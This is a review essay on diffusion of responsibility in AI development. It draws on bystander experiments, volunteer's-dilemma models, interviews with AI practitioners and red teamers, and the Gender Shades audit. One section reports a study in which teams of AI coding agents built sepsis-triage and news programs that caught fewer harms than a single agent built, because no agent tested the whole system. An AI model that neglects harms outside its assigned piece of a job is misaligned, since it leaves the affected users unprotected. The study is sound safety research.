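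| Other people who could help | Participants | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener helps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column follows from Darley and Latané's formula. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With five listeners, P was 0.31, so the chance is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the larger number of people almost exactly offset this.

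Help would have come later with more listeners, though. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of receiving help within 45 seconds, while a victim with five had no chance. The sample was also small, with 52 women at one university in the main comparison.

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. People may therefore not notice diffusion of responsibility in themselves, so asking them why they didn't act is a poor way to detect it.

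The best evidence on real emergencies comes from street cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim. On average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present intervened, but each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. Philpot and colleagues note that later research has cast doubt on the newspaper account of the Genovese murder.

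The definition of helping was broad enough to include calming touches. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that the cameras covered areas with many bars and nightclubs, where drink may have affected people's judgement of risk. But the result fits other evidence. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to step in.

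### The volunteer's dilemma

People who care about a harm may still wait, hoping somebody else will deal with it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. Each of *N* people will suffer a loss *a* unless at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts suffers a smaller loss *c*. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like someone else to do it.

Let q be the chance that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts pays c for certain. Someone who does nothing loses a only if all N − 1 others do nothing too, which has probability qᴺ⁻¹. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally costly on average:

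c = a × qᴺ⁻¹, so q = (c/a)^(1/(N − 1))

The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ, or

(c/a)^(N/(N − 1))

If acting costs a tenth of the loss (c/a = 0.1), the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, but the chance of failure never exceeds c/a, which is 10% here, so this kind of free riding can't explain why an organisation nearly always ignores a problem that is easy to fix.

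The loss a is how much the harm would hurt or bother the potential volunteer, which may be much less than the victim's loss. An engineer who risks a promotion by delaying a launch, and who would feel little if strangers came to harm, stands to lose more by acting than by letting the harm happen. She would not act even if she were the only person who could, so dividing responsibility among fewer people would not change her decision, but protecting her promotion might.

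The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone faces the same cost and loss, knows about the danger, and knows that the others know. It also assumes that one person's action solves the whole problem, and that people decide at the same moment, without talking, and all follow the same strategy. If they could talk, they could agree on who will act.

Experiments support the prediction about individuals but not the one about groups. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less in larger groups, but that it was also rarer for nobody to volunteer.

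*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes a game in which one participant kept losing money until somebody paid to stop the loss. Most people helped at once when they were the only one who could, and waited longer when two or four people could. Yet victims with more potential helpers got help sooner and more often. Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences in people's willingness to help, since about 30% never helped. At that rate, the chance that every potential helper would never help is 30% with one person, 9% with two and under 1% with four.

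The delays also make it easier to tell free riding from diffusion of responsibility. A free rider is willing to help but hopes somebody else will help first, while a person affected by diffusion feels less duty to help. Campos-Mercade argues that diffusion could explain why people help less often in groups, but not why they help later.

### Teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running the same Anthropic model. In the basic team, one agent acted as project manager, split the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. The coders could not message one another.

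One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. In another job, a program that recommends news articles had to avoid misinformation and attract views, but the false articles were generally more popular.

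The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points safer each arrangement was than the basic team, averaged over five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Sepsis, after allowing for checks and fixes | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
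| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document set out the requirements before work began. On average, a lead alone brought sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent, but it made no clear difference on the news job. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy.

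To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen it cause harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis job, teams did these things less often than single agents, and the difference accounted for 84% of the gap between them. In the news job it accounted for only 16%, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result well but the news result poorly. Even the 84% does not prove that this difference caused the gap, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. They also told the model how each run had turned out, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

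Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any fault it saw did not help either. Those coders had much the same duty as a safety lead but shared it with seven others, so the result matches Darley and Latané's idea that the pressure to act is strongest when it falls on one person.

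More capable models did not consistently work better in teams. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent but were only 3 points less safe on the news job. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. The researchers also used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, but a hospital manager might choose a different one.

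### From bystanders and AI agents to researchers

Unlike the students in the seizure experiment, machine learning researchers know their colleagues, have months to act and can agree on who will check what. This should weaken diffusion of responsibility. But researchers also have managers, deadlines and careers, which can make speaking up harder than going for help was for the students.

The reassuring result from street cameras is the one that applies least well to machine learning. A fight is loud and everyone nearby can see it, but a biased model harms people its developers never meet, so somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can act. Campos-Mercade describes a related mechanism, pluralistic ignorance, in which people in an unclear situation see others doing nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong. A team could similarly conclude that a model's errors are not a problem because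 nobody seems worried, even if nobody has measured them.

The finding that some people never help suggests one way team composition could affect whether anyone acts. One willing person is enough to deal with a harm, and someone from the group at risk may feel more of the loss. A larger and more varied team is more likely to include such a person. None of these experiments tested this idea on AI developers, and relying on it would add to the unpaid duties of the people most at risk.

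The behavior of the AI agents is good evidence about such agents, which companies now use for much of their programming, but weaker evidence about people. Every agent on a team ran on the same model, none had a career to protect, and all had been trained to follow instructions closely. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds it can cause harm of its own.

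The structure of the problem is more likely to carry over. If a manager divides a job into eight parts, a fault that appears only when the parts run together is outside everyone's assignment. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes something similar inside companies. Engineers may expect business managers or liability officers to consider wider social effects, managers may see their job as producing good products and revenue, and the ethicists a company consults may have no real influence. Practitioners' own accounts of passing on responsibility often describe a similar pattern.

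### Four barriers to finding who is answerable

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She and her colleagues later argued in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022) that machine learning makes these barriers harder to overcome.

A machine learning system usually passes through many hands. Different people may define the task, collect the data, choose a type of model, train many versions, select one and monitor it after release. Bias can enter at any stage and grow at later ones. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the finished product then harms one group, the first company may be at fault for not stating what its model was unsuitable for, or the second for not checking. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace such harms with enough effort,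 and that the difficulty is therefore not a permanent excuse.

Programmers have long described bugs as an unavoidable part of software, which suggests that nobody is to blame for them. This excuse sounds more plausible in machine learning, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any missed tumour as one of the expected errors, and if accuracy falls after release, they can call that a bug. The 94% is also an average, so it may hide a much higher error rate for dark-skinned patients.

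Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for harm to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A computer may be the immediate cause of a harm, but it has no intentions. People can also blame mathematics or chance. When journalists found racial bias in a tool for predicting reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. Changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour detector works, so a developer may attribute missed tumours to randomness, even though somebody chose to release that version of the detector.

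Technology companies claim strong property rights over their software while using their terms of service to deny responsibility for what it does. Some refuse outside audits, saying their systems are trade secrets. Others blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say Tesla did over accidents involving its Autopilot.

People can stop accepting these excuses. Many computer scientists treated unfair discrimination as a fault to correct and developed training methods that compensate for biased data, although they could have dismissed it as a bug or as an inherent property of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues offer examples and arguments but don't count how often companies use each excuse or how often it works.

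### How the public assigns blame

If blaming the computer works as an excuse, people who blame an AI system should blame its makers less. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested how people assign blame in three experiments with 1,153 participants. Each participant read a short scenario about Taylor. In one, a company's AI system rejected her job application. In others, a hospital's system gave her a low priority in the emergency room, and she either received medicine or died.

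The researchers also varied the system's explanation. It gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and its deployer deserved, and how much responsibility each had for making sure that the decision was correct. The average ratings for responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

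| Experiment | AI system | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 2.66 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| Emergency room | 3.26 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Emergency room, with more types of case | 3.27 | 4.33 | 4.93 |

Participants also put substantial blame on both developers and deployers. A discriminatory explanation increased blame mainly for the developer, while the patient's death increased it mainly for the hospital. An ordinary explanation did not affect blame for either, which casts some doubt on the view that explainable AI alone will make it clearer whom to blame.

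Discrimination had almost no effect on how much people blamed the machine, which depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. At least in these stories, participants who blamed the machine also put slightly more blame on the developer than others did, rather than shifting blame from the developer to the machine.

The stories were much simpler than a real AI supply chain, with one developer, one deployer and no outside supplier of data or models. The participants were also judging other people, so the results don't show whether developers feel responsible for what they build, or whether public blame would change what they do.

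### Full responsibility for several people

Participants in these experiments could give both the developer and the deployer the highest rating, so they did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. There is a good philosophical argument that blame does not have to be divided this way. Suppose two engineers separately discover that a screening tool misses cancers on dark skin. Either could stop the release, but both stay silent. Each can truthfully say that the other could have stopped it. If that excused one of them, it would excuse both, and nobody would be responsible for a harm that two people knew about and could easily have prevented. So it excuses neither, and each is as responsible as if she had been alone.

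Thompson proposed a broadly similar solution to the problem of many hands. He wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, instead of habitually blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that many or even all of the people involved in an AI system could be accountable for it.

Compensation is different, because a patient should not receive the full cost of an injury twice. Lima and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a starting point for the law. Under the usual form of this rule, an injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible, who must then recover the others' shares from them.

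The argument is weaker when no single person could have prevented the harm. One of 500 people who labelled photographs of moles could not have known that nearly all the photographs showed pale skin, and refusing to label her share would have changed nothing. It would be unfair to hold her fully responsible. This excuse does not apply to the person who bought the photographs and never asked about skin colour.

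Making everyone fully responsible is also a poor way to organise the work beforehand. Srinivasan and colleagues made every coder in a team responsible for the whole system, and this did not reliably make the system safer. A company could name one person to check for bias, and anyone else who knew of a fault and kept quiet would still deserve blame.

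## Interviews with AI practitioners

The experiments on bystanders and AI agents don't show whether people who build AI for a living behave the same way. Several groups of researchers have interviewed such people. Interviews can reveal why an engineer who knew about a problem kept quiet, which an experiment might miss. But they can't show whether one team's product treats people more fairly than another's, because the interviewers don't test the products.

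### Developers' views of diverse teams

In 2024, de Souza Santos and colleagues gathered the views of 25 people at a software company with about 1,200 employees in Brazil and Portugal. The participants worked on four AI projects for different clients. One project translated Brazilian Sign Language in real time, and another used face recognition to guide a device that applies lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments. The third involved computer models of industrial processes for an oil and gas company, and the fourth involved language models for education. Sixteen of the participants were men, eight were women and one was non-binary. Twenty were white, although most Brazilians are Black or mixed-race.

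The researchers identified six ways in which participants thought diversity helped:

- People with different backgrounds noticed different biases, such as a design that treated men's habits as the default.
- Working with them made colleagues think more about users unlike themselves.
- Teams were quicker to recognise discrimination that others might dismiss as a rare exception.
- They discussed more often whose needs a decision served.
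- They combined technical skill with personal experience on problems that more data alone would not fix.
- Checking for bias became everyone's job instead of a separate task for one person.

The clearest example concerns a deaf colleague. One participant said that this person's presence made the team, which had treated accessibility as a side issue, rethink how people would interact with the product. Another said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked". This was probably the sign-language project, where a deaf colleague would have known far more than most hearing engineers about how people sign. If so, a paid adviser might have given the company some of the same help.

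One team added people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, to its training data because standard models had failed to represent them. A participant also said that an early decision to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions on the team had led to fairer training data. The diversity claim predicts this kind of change, but nobody measured whether the finished systems made fewer mistakes as a result.

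The researchers illustrate the six roles with 15 quotations, but only the one about the deaf colleague describes something that happened. The rest are general beliefs or predictions, for instance that an all-white team might have nobody who would notice racial bias. That prediction is plausible, but someone could make it without having worked on a diverse team.

No participant described conflict or tension in a diverse team, although other research on software teams has often found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers, because the interviewers knew their identities and the questions were about how diversity helps reduce bias. The researchers also chose projects for convenience and asked participants to suggest colleagues, which may have favoured people interested in the subject. They did not compare the teams' products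 with those of less diverse teams.

### A second paper on the same interviews

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* appeared in August 2026, five months after the paper on team diversity. Programmers use the term "code smell" for a feature of a program, such as duplicated code, that suggests a deeper flaw without proving that one exists. A "bias smell" is likewise a sign that a project may produce an unfair system. The paper lists six:

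| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified context | Training on people in front of a plain background, although users will be in crowded places |
| Unbalanced data | A model that is 90% accurate but gets an entire class wrong |
| Unsuitable measures | Trusting overall accuracy for a model that then fails in use |
| Unplanned testing | Testing a model on the same data that trained it |
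| Ignoring differences among users | Labels that reflect only the labeller's view |
| Homogeneous team | No members with the experience to notice what the others overlook |

The first four are technical, and any team, diverse or not, could use a checklist to look for them. So even participants who believed strongly in diverse teams attributed a good deal of bias to ordinary shortcuts.

The two papers almost certainly use the same interviews, which would mean they are not independent support for the diversity claim. Both describe the same four projects, the same five weeks of interviews, and 25 people with identical totals for gender, race, job and education. Both quote a nearly identical remark, that people without experience of a situation may lack the sensitivity to test for bias, but under different participant numbers.

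According to de Souza Santos and colleagues, later rounds of interviews for *Bias Smells* focused on team diversity, although the paper's list of interview questions does not mention it. Participants therefore did not necessarily bring it up themselves. *Bias Smells* also draws on two of the company's online discussion groups and on test documents from the oil and gas project, but all its quotations about homogeneous teams come from the interviews.

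The reported interview lengths are also inconsistent. De Souza Santos and colleagues say that interviews lasted 23 to 42 minutes and produced 4 hours and 49 minutes of audio. Even excluding the three participants who answered in writing, 22 interviews of at least 23 minutes would have lasted more than eight hours. The mistake doesn't affect what participants said, but it is a reason to be careful with the paper's details.

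### How developers pass responsibility along

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives the best account of how responsibility gets lost between developers. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, mostly engineers, in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. Some worked for companies, others for universities or on open-source projects. All but one were men, so the interviews offer little evidence on whether men and women see their responsibilities differently.

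Widder and Nafus trace the problem to modularity. Programmers divide a large system into modules and hide the details of each so that other people can use it without understanding how it works. This lets them build large systems quickly. Widder and Nafus argue that developers then come to see responsibility as modular too, ending at the edge of their own module. Three interviewees at different points in the AI supply chain illustrate this.

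Near the start of the chain, an academic had developed a general procedure for improving machine learning models. Its uses were "potentially endless", so he saw no harm specific to it, only the ways anyone could misuse machine learning. Another interviewee, whose work was similarly general, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines, who has not made a gun even if a customer uses the pipe for gun barrels.

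An engineer in the middle of the supply chain built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. He also did not expect anyone to check his demonstration for bias, since its audience cared mainly about performance figures such as speed. He assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and he held the client who released the service ultimately responsible. Widder and Nafus point out that he could have examined the framework or chosen a different one.

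Further down the supply chain, a technical lead made virtual reality software for the defence industry. His company vetted its customers, but programme managers dealt with them for him. He preferred this because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried that his product depended on headsets from Facebook, a company he did not trust.

The academic left responsibility to whoever used his procedure, the translation engineer assigned it to people at both earlier and later stages of development, and the technical lead left part of it to colleagues in his own company. Responsibility therefore doesn't simply end up with the last developer. If three such people had worked on one product, it might have reached the public without anyone testing it for bias.

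The students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment denied that the presence of others had affected them, but the engineers openly said that the responsibility was somebody else's. Widder and Nafus thought the engineers were stating what they took to be facts, not making excuses. Much of the problem therefore seems to be a professional norm, which people can describe in an interview. The presence of other developers may also have weakened the engineers' sense of duty without their noticing, as the presence of others seems to have done with the students.

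Some interviewees also lacked the knowledge to judge harm. A student building cancer-detection software did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how much light it let in, so he could not tell how the machine limited his data. At one company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a user researcher who regularly spoke to customers thought he might have had more to contribute. Another interviewee knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of how clients used the software if he had 10,000.

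Practitioners gave bias more attention than many other harms. News reports about face recognition had made it familiar, and developers could measure it within their own module. One researcher who worked for the military was more concerned about measurable bias in weapons than about bias in his customers' decisions on whom to target. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, another set of interviews with 25 practitioners, found that they often dealt with fairness but focused less on accountability.

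Contact with the people whom a product affects seemed to make developers feel more responsible. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study of AI developers, interviewees wanted to prevent harm but ultimately put the main responsibility on users. The one who worked on health care, however, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Widder and Nafus heard about a team developing a body scanner whose members scanned themselves and shared their reactions. An interviewee from that team said that trust between colleagues, not anything the company did, had made it possible to discuss ethical concerns.

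These cases suggest another explanation for the deaf colleague's influence, which is that working with this person brought developers closer to users. Hiring people from an affected group is one way to do this, but developers may get a similar effect from testing a product on themselves or working with patients. Colleagues are still an imperfect substitute for users. A team of healthy young men who scan their own bodies could easily miss how the results would affect someone with an eating disorder.

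In one case, a developer's discomfort helped to end a project. A client wanted software to track garment workers' movements. The developer inspected the videos for the project and saw that the workers' day ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. She realised that the software could report people for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who looked closely at the videos. The case suggests that noticing a harm can change what gets built, though it doesn't show whether her gender played a part.

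Ethics work that did not fit neatly into a module often went to people with little status. Teams commonly gave it to contractors, one of whom wrote a team's first model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits. The only woman interviewed felt that colleagues had typecast her as the person who did the paperwork before a release. Widder and Nafus therefore offer good evidence that this work has low status, but almost none on how often it goes to women.

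Widder and Nafus's explanation has become standard. In the research review *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster names modularity and the supply-chain metaphor together as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also cites Widder and Nafus for the point that people take responsibility only for components they directly control. Both citations refer to the same 27 interviews, so they add no new evidence.

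### Late tests and junior testers

In principle, testers could catch the harms that developers leave to someone else. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Fifteen were men, their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees described tests that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault could mean rebuilding the product and delaying its launch. One tester said his boss had hinted that they "needed to let the blue team win". The blue team was the engineers who defended the system. Another tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors. The engineers could not fix the flaw, and angry managers ordered the testers to stop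 attacking.

Other organisations limited what testers looked for. On one government project, a tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A demeaning answer that contained none of the listed terms could have passed. Lists like this partly reflect Chinese rules on content, so the finding may not apply outside China.

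An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant with AI safety rules, because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender. The company knew what the rules required and chose to do as little as it thought it could get away with, so this is not diffusion of responsibility. Clearer duties would probably not have changed its decision.

Testers also had little influence over developers. One project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Whatever their background, such testers might find a fault and still be unable to get anyone to fix it.

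The interviews offer some support for using a wider range of testers. Few of the red teams did research on the people who would use the product, and when Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers. One researcher said that in-house testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in predictable places. That is a reason to bring in outsiders, but they could be of any race or gender.

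Having more women on a red team can also be a sign of unequal treatment. The engineer at the online retailer said that most of her team's testers had once been men, but that managers had gradually given all the work on AI-generated pornography to women. A man who had resigned told her the work had affected his sex life, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women, but most of their evidence about women comes from this one interviewee.

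### Ethics staff who cannot stop a launch

Large companies also employ specialists to make their AI systems fairer and safer. Rakova and her colleagues interviewed people in industry, mainly at major companies, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), which examines how a company's culture and structure affect this work. Ren and colleagues conclude from it that a responsible AI policy has little effect unless the company's structure fits its daily practice. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* (2021), Rakova wrote that responsible AI initiatives at leading technology companies had recently produced more public setbacks than visible change.

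Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe the obstacles in more detail in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who focused on responsible AI. About 60% of the interviewees were men, and about half were white. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

Most colleagues welcomed the ethics staff, at least in conversation. But product managers controlled the time and money needed for any change, and they were under pressure to launch on schedule. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. A former employee of a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if doing so would interfere with a launch.

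Companies also judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and few of these measures related to ethics. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that slowing users down would cost less than not doing so, and he never saw strong enough evidence. When ethics staff recommended tools that measure fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

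Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what others had already tried. Ethics staff relied on personal contacts to get anything done, so they had to start again whenever the company moved those contacts to other teams.

A director at a large technology company described something close to the diffusion of responsibility. He said he had never consulted the fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed every launch. He also said that fairness problems rarely came up, because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

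These companies had assigned people to look for harm but usually had not given them the authority to require changes. One employee tried to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. A minority of interviewees described a more formal process, in which every project began with an assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly thought well of it.

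### The personal cost of speaking up

Where a company had no formal process, a problem often got attention only if someone was willing to raise it forcefully, and interviewees thought doing so could damage their careers. One said that calling loudly for a delay was risky because it wasn't part of the normal process. Another, a white man, had started the ethics work at his company but later left. He expected to have to blow the whistle one day, and he saw no protection for people who did.

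Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. A Black woman who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that the people most committed to the work often came from these groups, and that their own experience of discrimination made the work feel different to them. She often felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and felt she had to stay diplomatic when colleagues responded with hostility. Many interviewees also cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risk.

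The diversity claim and the responsibility claim are connected. If a company hires a more varied staff so that somebody will notice harms to different groups, but gives nobody the duty or power to fix them, any benefit depends on the new employees doing extra work at their own risk. The people the system is most likely to harm then also take on the work and risk of preventing that harm.

Hiring more such people might not even lead to more warnings. In the volunteer's dilemma, whether people act depends on how much they would lose by acting compared with how much it would trouble them if nobody did. Suppose a harm to her own group would trouble an engineer twice as much as it would trouble her colleagues, but she would also lose twice as much by speaking up. The ratio is the same, so the model gives no reason to expect her to be more willing to act.

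The evidence that marginalised employees face greater risk consists of personal experiences and impressions. Ali and colleagues did not compare promotions or dismissals between groups. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews may understate the risk if the people with the most to lose stayed silent, or overstate it if people with grievances were keener to talk.

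The developers in Brazil and Portugal had praised fairness as a duty shared by the whole team, while the ethics staff described companies where a shared duty often went undone. Both descriptions could be accurate. Someone on a small project can raise a problem with the colleagues who will fix it, whereas the ethics staff had to persuade people in other departments. The developers' examples were also about improving a product, which colleagues are more likely to welcome than a delay.

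### How common these experiences are

The four sets of interviews cover 94 people in all, unless someone took part in more than one:

| Researchers | People | Men | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Souza Santos and colleagues | 25 | 16 | One software company in Brazil and Portugal |
| Widder and Nafus | 27 | 26 | Companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | 15 | Technology and consulting firms |
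| Ren and colleagues | 17 | 15 | Companies, universities and government projects in China |

Only the interviews in Brazil and Portugal focused on team diversity, so the interview evidence for its benefits comes mainly from one company. The evidence on responsibility is stronger, because researchers who interviewed different kinds of workers in different countries heard similar stories of people leaving a harm for somebody else to deal with.

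Small sets of interviews are good for discovering that a problem exists but much worse for measuring how common it is. If a problem affected one practitioner in ten, 25 interviews with randomly chosen practitioners would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of including at least one who had experienced it. But if 5 of the 25 reported it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. None of these researchers chose interviewees at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

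Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of an ethics or responsible AI team there. Six replied, and only one had. Even if the six had been a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This suggests that the ethics staff's frustrations are common among outside experts too. But an auditor with only one ignored recommendation would count towards the 80%, so the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignore.

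## Audits and case histories

Audits are structured tests of finished systems. Unlike interviews, they can measure how well a product works for different people. Auditors usually run a system on people from several groups and compare its errors. They don't need the company's help, but they learn little about who built the system or how. Case histories trace a known harm back through the people involved.

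### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in this field, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a suitable set of faces. In IJB-A, a US government test set that was meant to be geographically diverse, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The researchers instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all have many women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers chose skin type over race because people with the same racial label can look very different and racial categories vary between countries.

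The table shows how often each program chose the wrong gender.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If each group's error rate stayed the same but the test set had the same mix of people as the older IJB-A set, IBM's overall error would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. A company that relied on IJB-A could honestly have reported an error rate less than half as high.

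The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 24% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. However, only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few for a precise error rate.

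The audit established a disparity but not its cause. The companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in those data. They also noted that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Any of these causes could produce the same results, whatever the team's makeup. Telling them apart would require retraining the same program on different photographs, which outsiders could not do.

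### How the auditors came to the problem

Buolamwini has often described how, as a student, she used face-detection software that could not find her face. At MIT she discovered that it worked when she put on a white mask. In a TED talk she said that a robot in Hong Kong had also failed to detect her face, because its makers had used the same ready-made software. The fault had passed from one product to another, and apparently nobody had fixed it.

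Gebru told The Correspondent that she first learned that courts were using algorithms to predict reoffending from a 2016 article by the news organisation ProPublica. She then recognised a flaw in her own research, which tried to predict crime rates, among other things, from images. Her data recorded reported crimes and arrests, not who had committed crimes. The article alerted her to this bias, which being Black had not been enough to do. In the same report, the researcher Kate Crawford argued that people whom a system serves badly will see its limits first, which fits Buolamwini's experience better than Gebru's.

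Their backgrounds also seem to have influenced the design of the audit. Gebru wrote in *Race and Gender* that she and Buolamwini, one a lighter-skinned and the other a darker-skinned Black woman, understood that the meaning of race varies by place and period. Both women cited their life experience and their reading about how race and gender combine as reasons for analysing skin type and gender together. If they had analysed the two separately, the highest error rate they found for IBM would have been 22.4%, for all darker-skinned people, instead of 34.7%.

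This is good evidence that researchers' experience can affect what they test. It doesn't show that other researchers would have missed the problem, or that the companies had no women or Black employees who could have found it.

### The companies' improvement

Microsoft and IBM released new versions less than six months after the audit appeared, according to Gebru. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test on the same portraits. The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM.

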